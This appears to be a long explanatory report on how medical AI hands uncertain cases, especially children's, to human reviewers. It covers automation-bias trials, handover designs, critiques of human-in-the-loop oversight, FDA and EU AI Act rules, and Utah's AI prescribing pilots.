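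The study has other limits. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could explain part of the change. The clinicians took about 20 minutes over nine cases and knew that no patient depended on them. At a bedside, they could have examined the patient again, ordered a test or called a colleague. They also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, which might lead a doctor on a ward to ask for help, but the survey didn't offer that option. Doctors may also be more willing to treat a sick infant than an adult as a precaution, so the shift toward undertreatment could be smaller or absent in children.

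### Wrong advice and AI-trained physicians

The alternative to hiding a doubtful output is to show it and rely on the clinician to notice any errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this approach that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

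Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The score for the leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases.

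Some physicians may have abandoned a right answer because of bad advice. Others may have lacked only the good advice that the comparison group received, and would have done just as badly alone. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group without AI. Jabbour and colleagues did measure performance without AI, and found that it fell from 62% to 50% when the advice was wrong. That drop is the better estimate of how far wrong advice misleads people.

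Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem with a training course. The physicians had 12 minutes a case, far more than many clinics allow, and using the AI was optional. Training of this kind also teaches doctors about software rather than children. A doctor who doesn't know what a healthy thymus looks like on a baby's X-ray will not recognize the error when software labels it as diseased lung, however well they understand automation bias.

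### Five ways to hand over a case

Several designs fall between hiding an output and showing it plainly. Suppose a model gives a toddler's chest X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia, and the system hands the case to a doctor.

| Handover | What the doctor gets with the X-ray |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| Notice of deferral | "The model defers to you" |
| List of options | "Pneumonia, normal" |
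| Confidence rating | "Pneumonia", 60%, amber light |
| Guided deferral | A reason for pneumonia, a reason against it, and 60% |

When software abstains without telling the doctor, its silence is neutral only if the doctor expected no output. In a department where software marks every fracture it detects, an unmarked film normally means that it found none, so a silent abstention looks the same as a negative result. The cases without AI in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment don't test this, because the clinicians had not yet seen the software. A notice of deferral removes the ambiguity in principle, but the experiment suggests that some clinicians still interpret it as a negative result. This is a problem for LaRocco and colleagues' proposal to show no recommendation when the model lacks relevant data. Young children are the most likely subjects of such a notice, and a missed treatment can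 harm them quickly.

A **list of options** shows the doctor what the model has not ruled out. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments with 600 paid participants, who were not clinicians, on general classification tasks. Participants were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists or no help, but not consistently faster. But when the model did particularly badly on some group in the data, its lists lowered people's accuracy on that group. Lists for infants from a model trained on adults could easily have the same effect, because a reviewer who picks from a list that lacks the right answer will be wrong.

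A doctor given a list must also decide how to choose from it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the items are not ranked, so there is no single best way to use them. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, physicians who had an AI's list of possible diagnoses gave the same diagnoses as the AI significantly more often than physicians without one. Senior physicians and those who distrusted AI were more reluctant to adopt diagnoses from the list.

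Physicians who saw confidence ratings scored higher in a second Pakistani trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

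That is the best evidence so far that a case-by-case warning helps doctors resist bad advice, and the warning came from other models' ratings, not from the confidence of the model that gave the advice. The test was favorable, though, because other models can probably spot an error a researcher planted more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three had learned mostly from adult cases, they might give a green light to the same mistake about a baby.

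Showing doctors where software is uncertain can also change how much they trust it without making them more accurate. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans, with and without a map of its uncertainty. With the map, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds, but these changes are improvements only when the outline is correct.

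In **guided deferral**, the reviewer receives the machine's arguments along with the case. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, objected that ordinary deferral leaves the expert entirely unassisted on the hardest cases, while a ready-made answer encourages the expert to rely on it. They proposed that the machine supply guidance and leave the decision to the human. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that does this for written reports of spinal scans. For each possible disorder, a language model writes its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, it gave a 60% probability of a narrowed nerve opening. Its reason for the diagnosis was that the report described a compressed nerve root, and its reason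 against was that the report never named the condition.

The system ranks cases by how far the model's probability, *p*, is from 0.5, using the formula 2 × |*p* − 0.5|. A probability of 0.6 scores 0.2 and one of 0.95 scores 0.9. The cases with the lowest scores go to a human. Strong and colleagues used a probability computed from the model's internal state, which ranked cases better than the probability the model wrote.

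Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them a spinal specialist, tested the guidance on the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Each participant answered first. If their answer matched the model's, they moved on. If it didn't, they read the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they were more accurate than the model. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is what a hospital would want from a reviewer.

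This evidence is promising but limited. The study had no group that was told only that the model disagreed, and a second look may help regardless of what the text says. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, nothing prompted a correction. The quality of the guidance also matters. *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) describes work by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians given plenty of accurate information about a model's recommendation outperformed the model, while those given plenty of partly accurate information did worse than it. A model trained on adults is likely to give only partly accurate reasons about a child. For example, it might correctly describe a shadow beside the heart but attribute it to an adult disease.

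The order of events may matter as much as the format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people who saw an AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. The effect was strong even among physicians when an explanation came with the recommendation. Participants in the study by Strong and colleagues committed to an answer before seeing anything from the AI. In a sensible handover of a child's case, the reviewer would likewise read the X-ray and record an answer before seeing the model's output, the explanation for it and the ages of the patients in its training data. This takes longer, so it would be more practical for the few cases a system escalates than in a department where doctors check every case.

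### Whether the reviewer can catch the error

However an escalated case is presented, it has to reach someone who can judge it. Pediatric radiologists objected far more often to general radiologists' reports on children than to those of their pediatric colleagues, and a study of broken hips found a similar gap. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians read children's X-rays with and without AI. Two radiologists, with 12 and 15 years of experience, each had an AUC above 0.86 without AI. A junior radiologist and two emergency physicians averaged 0.735 without it and 0.818 with it. The AI closed more than half of the gap, but a hospital would still have done better to send the X-ray to a senior radiologist working without it. The study had only five readers, so the exact figures mean little.

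Expertise only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. A pediatric radiologist who has watched a tool perform well on teenagers for months is in a similar position when it makes a mistake about an infant.

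*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight asymmetry" for a situation in which a particular person has to verify and correct an AI's output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. The term applies to a specific reviewer doing a specific task, so the same nurse might be well placed to check a feeding schedule but badly placed to check a summary of three months of care. Because asymmetry depends on whether the reviewer has the means to do the task, a heavy responsibility doesn't create it by itself, and a serious shortage of knowledge, time or authority can create it even when the responsibility is light.

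The study uses the discharge of newborns from intensive care as its test case, but it did not observe any AI in use there. It analyzed 64 public Reddit threads, with 2,848 comments, mostly from communities of nurses and other health workers. One set of threads was about sending patients home, and a smaller set was about AI-written notes. The main findings about AI notes rest on four threads from two communities. Reddit users choose what to post, nobody verified their accounts, and much of the discharge material came from general nursing forums. The study can suggest how oversight might fail, but it can't show how often it does.

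Contributors described a baby's readiness for discharge as something nobody could judge from the record alone. Some of the relevant information was in the notes, but the various professionals, the nurses who had watched the baby, and the family knew the rest. Suppose an AI drafts a discharge summary saying that the parents can manage tube feeding, because a nurse ticked that box on Tuesday. On Thursday night, a second nurse saw the father struggle with it and mentioned this to a colleague. A doctor who checks the draft against the record will find that they match. To catch the error, the doctor would have to talk to the second nurse or watch the father.

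A remote reviewer of an escalated case may also lack information that isn't in the file. An adult patient can often answer questions by telephone, but someone has to be in the room to assess a baby's breathing effort, color and alertness. A parent's remark that "she isn't feeding like she normally does" may never be recorded. A system that escalates a child's case should therefore give the reviewer the image, the score and a way to contact the family or the bedside nurse.

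Critics mention lack of time more than any other shortage. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to a cursory approval. Some of the Reddit contributors who used AI for notes said they drafted faster but then had to check and correct the result. Others expected managers to increase workloads in response to any time saved, before the need for checking had gone away. Atiku and colleagues conclude that a hospital should measure how much checking remains before it counts the savings. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial showed that time alone isn't enough.

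It is harder to tell whether clinicians have real authority, because nearly all of them are formally allowed to overrule software. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Agreeing with the tool takes no effort but may lead to a needless biopsy. To overrule it, the doctor has to write a justification, reassure the patient and risk blame if the tool turns out to be right. The pressure to agree is probably stronger when the patient is a child, since few doctors want to explain to parents why they ignored a cancer warning.

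A reviewer without the final say can still be effective. In several of the Reddit accounts, nurses could not decide on a discharge themselves but could reach someone who would listen, and Atiku and colleagues count this as working oversight. This suggests that hospitals without a pediatric specialist on site could have a cheap safeguard for escalated children's cases if the local doctor who reviews the case has the phone number of a specialist who can be reached at night.

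### The case against relying on a human in the loop

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the whole approach puts too much of a burden on clinicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) notes that regulators and hospitals test some aspects of a product but leave much of the responsibility for safe use to the individual clinician, and he argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for it. In an interview with Michigan Law, he gives three reasons: double-checking takes time they don't have, people come to defer to a machine that is usually right, and most doctors trained before anyone taught doctors to look for algorithmic errors.

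He also objects that the expert is often absent. If a tool can do work that used to need an ophthalmologist, but an ophthalmologist still has to check it, patients who don't have one are no better off. The ACCESS trial of eye exams for young people with diabetes supports this.

According to the summary of Price's article in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, hospitals that keep a human in the loop should for now give that person a clear, limited task, with training and monitoring. In the long run, Price wants regulators to test AI systems as independent tools that work with little expert supervision, and experts to audit random samples once the tools are in use.

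A more radical version appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and their co-authors argue that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. According to Medical Economics, they cite evidence that when AI outperforms people, having a person double-check it makes the results worse, partly because experts tend to override advice that is better than their own judgment. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* relays a criticism that two of the paper's authors stand to gain directly from the future they describe. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't refute their argument.

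John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is "not a collection of tasks". He also told Axios, for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians have to be in the loop for now. Whyte's description of medicine fits much of a doctor's work, but it doesn't answer Price, because reading an X-ray for a fracture is a task, and a doctor who does it badly doesn't protect the patient.

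Results from children give a better answer. Ziegner and colleagues report enough figures to compare RBfracture alone, three junior doctors alone, and the same doctors with the software on the 1,672 X-ray studies from Leipzig. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the doctors' counts are averages.

| | Studies with a missed fracture | False alarms | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
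| Software alone | 61 | 154 | 215 |
| Doctors alone | 125 | 84 | 209 |
| Doctors with software | 97 | 69 | 166 |

The doctors with software made the fewest errors overall, but they missed about 36 more fractures than the software alone because they overlooked or rejected some of its correct marks. If a missed fracture does more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false alarm, the software alone had the better result. These doctors were beginners, and a senior pediatric radiologist would probably have kept more of the software's correct marks while still dismissing the false ones.

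Another option is to improve clinicians' review instead of abandoning it. In a commentary summarized by Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen accept that a clinician's presence is not enough. They say meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Escalation helps with time, because a doctor who checks 20 doubtful cases a day can give each one more attention than a doctor who checks 200 of every kind. It doesn't help with the other three requirements, and it relies on a confidence score that may be wrong about children.

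Price's long-term plan is hard to carry out in pediatrics because a regulator can't approve a tool as safe to use unsupervised until someone has tested it that way, and such tests hardly exist for the youngest children. His argument is strongest where no pediatric specialist is available. Where there is one, it is a reason to give that specialist better working conditions.

Price's short-term advice applies everywhere and takes little effort. He notes that people want different things from the human in the loop. Designers usually want accuracy, while patients may want someone to put their individual interests first or to protect their dignity. Parents of a sick child may need a person to explain the result kindly, and a nurse who does that very well may be unable to tell whether the result is right. A hospital that escalates a case should therefore say what it needs the person to do. A request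 that says only "Please review" leaves the doctor to guess. A pediatric radiologist can answer a specific question in seconds, such as "The software marked this shadow as diseased lung, and it was trained only on adults. Could it be a normal thymus?" A general doctor who reads the same question can see when to call for help.

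## Rules for reviewing children's cases and AI prescribing

Neither the FDA nor the European Union has a general rule requiring a human to review a medical AI's output when the patient is a child or the model's confidence is below a set number. Their rules affect such cases indirectly, through what companies must test and what hospitals must supervise. Utah has gone further by requiring two companies whose software prescribes medicines to escalate certain cases as a condition of operating.

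### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The law firm Covington summarizes it in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA paper grades risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and one for the consequence of relying on a wrong output.

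By these criteria, a chatbot that explains a growth chart to parents rates low on both scales, while software that calculates the dose of a newborn's injection and orders it without human approval rates high on both. Software that prescribes an acne cream without human approval rates high on the first scale but much lower on the second.

The patient's age and the model's confidence could affect a product's position on both scales, although neither scale measures them. A dosing error that an adult would barely notice can be dangerous for a baby, so a wrong output can have more serious consequences. Handing doubtful cases to a human could lower the risk on the first scale, because the software would act alone less often. A product for all ages would need either a separate grade for each age group or one grade based on the patients it could harm most, because a grade based on the average patient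 would mostly describe adults.

The FDA's paper is not binding, and the agency states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public, who had until October 19 to answer. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

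The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. That might bring tools to children sooner, since there is little evidence from children before approval. But monitoring would reveal errors on infants only if companies reported results by age.

The FDA also asks how device makers should handle updates to a language model that another company supplies. An update can worsen calibration, so a previously safe threshold might let through more errors even if the device maker hasn't changed its own software.

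### Existing FDA guidance and decisions

FDA guidance makes recommendations that companies don't have to follow. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices relies on descriptions of a model's accuracy overall and in subgroups. Subgroup results can show that a model does badly on children if the company tested enough of them. But a doctor can't tell from these results how far to trust the output for a particular child, and current rules don't require a calibrated confidence score for each output.

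The draft also assumes that a human interprets the output and makes the final decision, so it fits decision support better than autonomous systems. In January 2026 the FDA clarified which decision-support software it regulates as a device. LaRocco and colleagues count autonomous agents among the regulated software.

The FDA's decisions on individual products are binding and can be much more specific than the discussion paper. For example, the agency agreed on minimum accuracies with the maker of Canvas Dx, the autism aid. Covington notes that the FDA has made AI policy through individual decisions before. It accepted the first plans for changing an AI device after approval as early as 2020, years before it had guidance on them. A company that wants to sell an abstaining tool for children would probably learn more from the Canvas Dx decisions than from the discussion paper.

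### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that mentions children. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI, including software that reads scans or sorts patients by urgency, to fall into the law's "high-risk" category. Companies that break the rules for this category can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

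Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. It doesn't specify what they must do about that risk, so a developer could respond with an age limit, a warning or more testing. It also makes no distinction between age groups under 18, so the same requirement covers newborns and 17-year-olds.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that its human supervisors can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It doesn't require a human to check every medical output before anyone acts on it, so an act-and-escalate arrangement could comply if its supervisors can intervene in practice.

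Article 26 requires hospitals themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This may be the Act's most useful provision for children's cases. A general doctor who can't recognize a normal thymus arguably lacks the competence to supervise an AI that reads babies' chest X-rays, even if that doctor is well qualified to supervise its use on adults.

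Hospitals in the EU must also follow the developer's instructions, so an age limit in those instructions has legal force. If the instructions restrict a fracture reader to patients over 2, using it on a 1-year-old would breach this duty.

The Act's requirements on confidence are weaker. Developers have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of patients. They don't have to show a confidence score with each output or have the system refer a case to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold.

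Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the month when the high-risk duties become enforceable, but the Act as passed in 2024 set that date only for uses it lists by name, such as emergency triage. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including most diagnostic software, the date was August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A hospital should therefore check when the duties apply to each tool, such as an X-ray reader. Preparation may take a while, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

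### Utah's renewals pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. Under its contract with Doctronic, the state takes no action against the company for letting software renew prescriptions, as long as the company follows an agreed safety protocol. The protocol binds only Doctronic, and if the company breaks the contract's terms and can't fix the problem, the contract ends and the normal rules apply again.

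Some escalation triggers are specific. The software checks each prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Other triggers, such as the preset limit on clinical complexity, are broader. If the software can't identify the patient or read the label, it abstains and gives the patient an email address for technical support, and no clinician sees the case unless the patient seeks one out.

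The contract has no numerical confidence threshold. On its page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), Doctronic tells patients that the AI escalates whenever there is "clinical uncertainty or a safety concern", without explaining how it measures uncertainty. Doctronic also tells them there that a physician does not need to approve each renewal. This applies to the later stages of the pilot, but in the first stage physicians approve every renewal.

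The contract also sets no minimum age. Doctronic restricts its service in general to people aged 18 or older. A parent could not easily get around this limit, because the name on the prescription must match the account holder's verified identity. But the limit is the company's own policy rather than a safeguard the state negotiated.

This would matter if Doctronic opened the service to children. The approved list of 192 medicines includes several that children take, such as albuterol for asthma and acetaminophen for pain. The AI has to ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines, but not body weight. If a toddler takes a medicine at 15 milligrams per kilogram and grows from 10 to 12 kilograms, the right dose rises from 150 to 180 milligrams. The AI is only allowed to renew the existing prescription, so it would repeat the old dose unless something else triggered a review.

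In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. They invited the board to examine how often physicians disagreed with the AI and how often the AI escalated cases.

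That answer holds only for the first stage. The board was concerned that the AI would eventually renew prescriptions without a physician's approval, which is the purpose of the pilot. The early results were reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. When physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

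Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. But the first stage is short for the range of medicines it covers. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. With 192 medicines on the list, 250 patients is an average of 1.3 per medicine, so physicians may never see the AI renew some of them before it starts acting alone.

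### Utah's acne pilot

The renewals pilot covers only medicines a clinician has already prescribed. Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI start a new treatment. Patients answer questions and upload photographs of their face, and the Nolla Derm app scores the severity of their acne and chooses a treatment.

| | Renewals | Acne |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 192 that patients may already take | A short list of new skin treatments |
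| Age | 18 and over, by company policy | Not yet open to 13-year-olds |
| Physicians approve first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | A weekly sample |

The acne figures come from Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at roughly the next 500 patients, about 100 more than Bruce's figure.

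The entry on age is based on remarks by Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser. He told KSL he hopes the program will one day accept patients aged 13 and older, which implies that the current minimum is higher.

Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app escalates severe or complex acne to a doctor. Fadul told KSL that clinicians also take over when a patient needs a medicine other than a skin treatment, or when weekly check-ins show that the treatment isn't working. The check-ins are useful because they don't depend on the AI recognizing its own mistake. They work better for acne than they would for an infection, since a few weeks on the wrong cream rarely does lasting harm.

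The system may also have to hand over a case when its confidence is low. *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (2026), a news summary that a user reposted on the forum Free Republic, reports that the system must do so if it cannot "confidently select a treatment". This is weak evidence, and the phrase could mean a calibrated score or that no treatment on the list fits.

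According to the same summary, Nolla reports that clinicians agree with the AI's recommendations in more than 96% of cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to about four of the first 100 prescriptions. If a physician only preferred a different cream, the disagreement would be trivial, but if the physician noticed that the rash wasn't acne, that would be a good reason to extend the first stage.

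Lowering the age limit to 13 would be a reasonable next step, because acne is common in teenagers. Nolla could repeat the first stage for the new age group, since a good record with adults wouldn't show how well the AI does with 13-year-olds. Nolla should be far more cautious about going lower. Acne is rare between ages 1 and 7 and can be a sign of a hormone disorder, so a child of that age needs a doctor even if the AI grades the spots correctly.

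The second contract, with Nolla, is stricter in some ways than the first, with Doctronic. Doctronic's contract leaves injured patients free to seek compensation. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla also promises not to use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Every party must sign changes to Nolla's safety protocol, while the director of the AI office can amend Doctronic's in writing. The director says members of the medical board helped develop the acne pilot.

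Neither contract suspends federal law. LaRocco and colleagues believe the FDA's rules cover autonomous prescribing software, but they report that the agency had not cleared any such service when they wrote. They know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of bone marrow transplants, and physicians could veto its prescriptions.

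### What prescribers would accept

For *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Of those who answered, 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing unless the system escalated cases based on calibrated confidence.

When the researchers asked clinicians about AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, 23.5% supported it for low-risk refills in patients without complex conditions, 14% for the same refills in patients with complex conditions, and no more than 5% for any kind of new prescription. Doctronic's pilot is therefore close to the use that clinicians find most acceptable, while Nolla's is in a category that hardly any of them support, even though an acne cream is less dangerous than many of the medicines on Doctronic's list.

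The respondents also compared two systems that escalate cases, one calibrated and one uncalibrated, with a system that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). For safety, the calibrated system averaged 3.7 and the uncalibrated one 2.1. They apparently think a badly calibrated trigger is worse than none. This is debatable, because even a poor trigger sends some errors to a human, but it makes sense if the trigger leads people to relax their other checks.

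They did not agree on who should set the threshold. About 60% chose some kind of organization, such as a regulator or an independent clinical board, but no single option had a majority. Only 5.3% chose AI companies. In practice, companies often set the thresholds. Cognoa set the ones for Canvas Dx, within minimums agreed with the FDA. This may be a workable compromise, because the company has the data and the regulator has less reason to favor automating a large share of cases.

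The researchers then described two kinds of escalated case and asked what the clinician should see:

| Why the AI is uncertain | Competing options | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The case is ambiguous (aleatoric) | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The AI lacks relevant data (epistemic) | 36.9% | 46.9% |

A baby's case given to a model trained on adults belongs in the second row, where opinion was split. The paper's proposal to show no recommendation in such cases has more support than the alternative, but not a majority. The survey measures what clinicians want, which may differ from what helps them. When Jabbour and colleagues hid an AI's output, clinicians left out more of the treatments that patients needed.

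### Who is responsible for a bad outcome

The last part of the survey concerned a patient who has a serious reaction to a medicine that an AI prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the developer, the regulator, the health system, the patient's clinician and the patient. On average they held the three organizations more responsible than the two individuals, whether or not the AI had escalated the case.

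The AI's confidence made a small difference to the ratings. When the AI had not escalated, the organizations' rating was 0.29 points higher if the AI had been confidently wrong than if it had been unsure. When the AI had escalated and the clinician had agreed with it, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points lower if the AI had been confident. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as clinicians accepting more responsibility when they knowingly decide under uncertainty. The lower rating is consistent with that interpretation, but 0.16 points is a small difference on a five-point scale, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested the idea only indirectly.

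Respondents blamed patients least in every scenario, even though they knew the patient had consented to the AI. There is even less reason to blame the patient when the patient is a child and a parent gave the consent. Nolla's promise not to exclude its own liability is consistent with these views. The state's contract with Doctronic also protects physicians from professional discipline when their only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This spares them blame for a decision they didn't make, but it leaves the company as the main party with a reason to prevent errors.

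Liability was also the main worry in the written comments. One respondent would never want to use AI if the clinician could be held responsible at all. Escalating every child's case would move many decisions, and some of the legal risk, back to clinicians, who may reasonably expect enough time and information in return.

Most of the survey's respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. About 15 respondents (11%) were pediatricians, too few to show whether they think differently from other doctors. The researchers also did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility if they had little time to get to know the case.

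### Hospital policies and labels for children

A hospital can adopt a stricter rule than the law requires. Texas Children's Hospital, for example, requires a human to verify AI outputs. Because almost all patients at a children's hospital are children, this has much the same effect as a rule requiring review of children's cases. Reviewing everything has its usual drawbacks, but a large children's hospital can manage them better than most hospitals because it has pediatric specialists to do the checking.

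A general hospital needs to know which tools are safe for which ages, but many products don't carry that information. Pediatric radiologists have proposed child-specific labels and safety ratings. The most useful label would give the number and ages of the children in the tests and the product's accuracy in each age group.

A single safety rating for all children could mislead, though it would be easier to read. The adult chest X-ray AI that Shin and colleagues tested made most of its errors on children aged 2 or under, so a single rating would overstate its safety for that group and understate it for older children.

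One objection to mandatory labels is that they may lead companies to exclude children. A company that has to state whether its product works on children can either pay for a study or write "adults only", which costs almost nothing. Most of the devices that Zapotoczny and colleagues reviewed don't mention age in their intended use. If many of those became adult-only, children could lose access to tools that would help them.

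The loss would probably be smaller in the United States than in the EU. The FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practice, so an American doctor can often still use an adult product on a child. An "adults only" label would be better there than no mention of age, because it would warn the hospital to have a human review the output. In the EU, the duty to follow the instructions would make such a label much closer to a ban.

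Incentives could make it worthwhile for companies to test medical AI on children. US drug law has long let the FDA require studies in children for some medicines, and grant six more months of protection from competitors to companies that complete studies it has requested. That reward would be worth less for software, because companies replace it every few years.

The FDA already waives its application fee for devices that are only for children. The waiver doesn't help a company that wants to add children to an adult product, which is how most pediatric AI reaches the market. A better-targeted incentive would reduce the fee for any product with good evidence from a stated age band, with the largest reduction for infants. But the fee is only part of the cost, so public money might do more good if spent on a shared set of infant images for testing.
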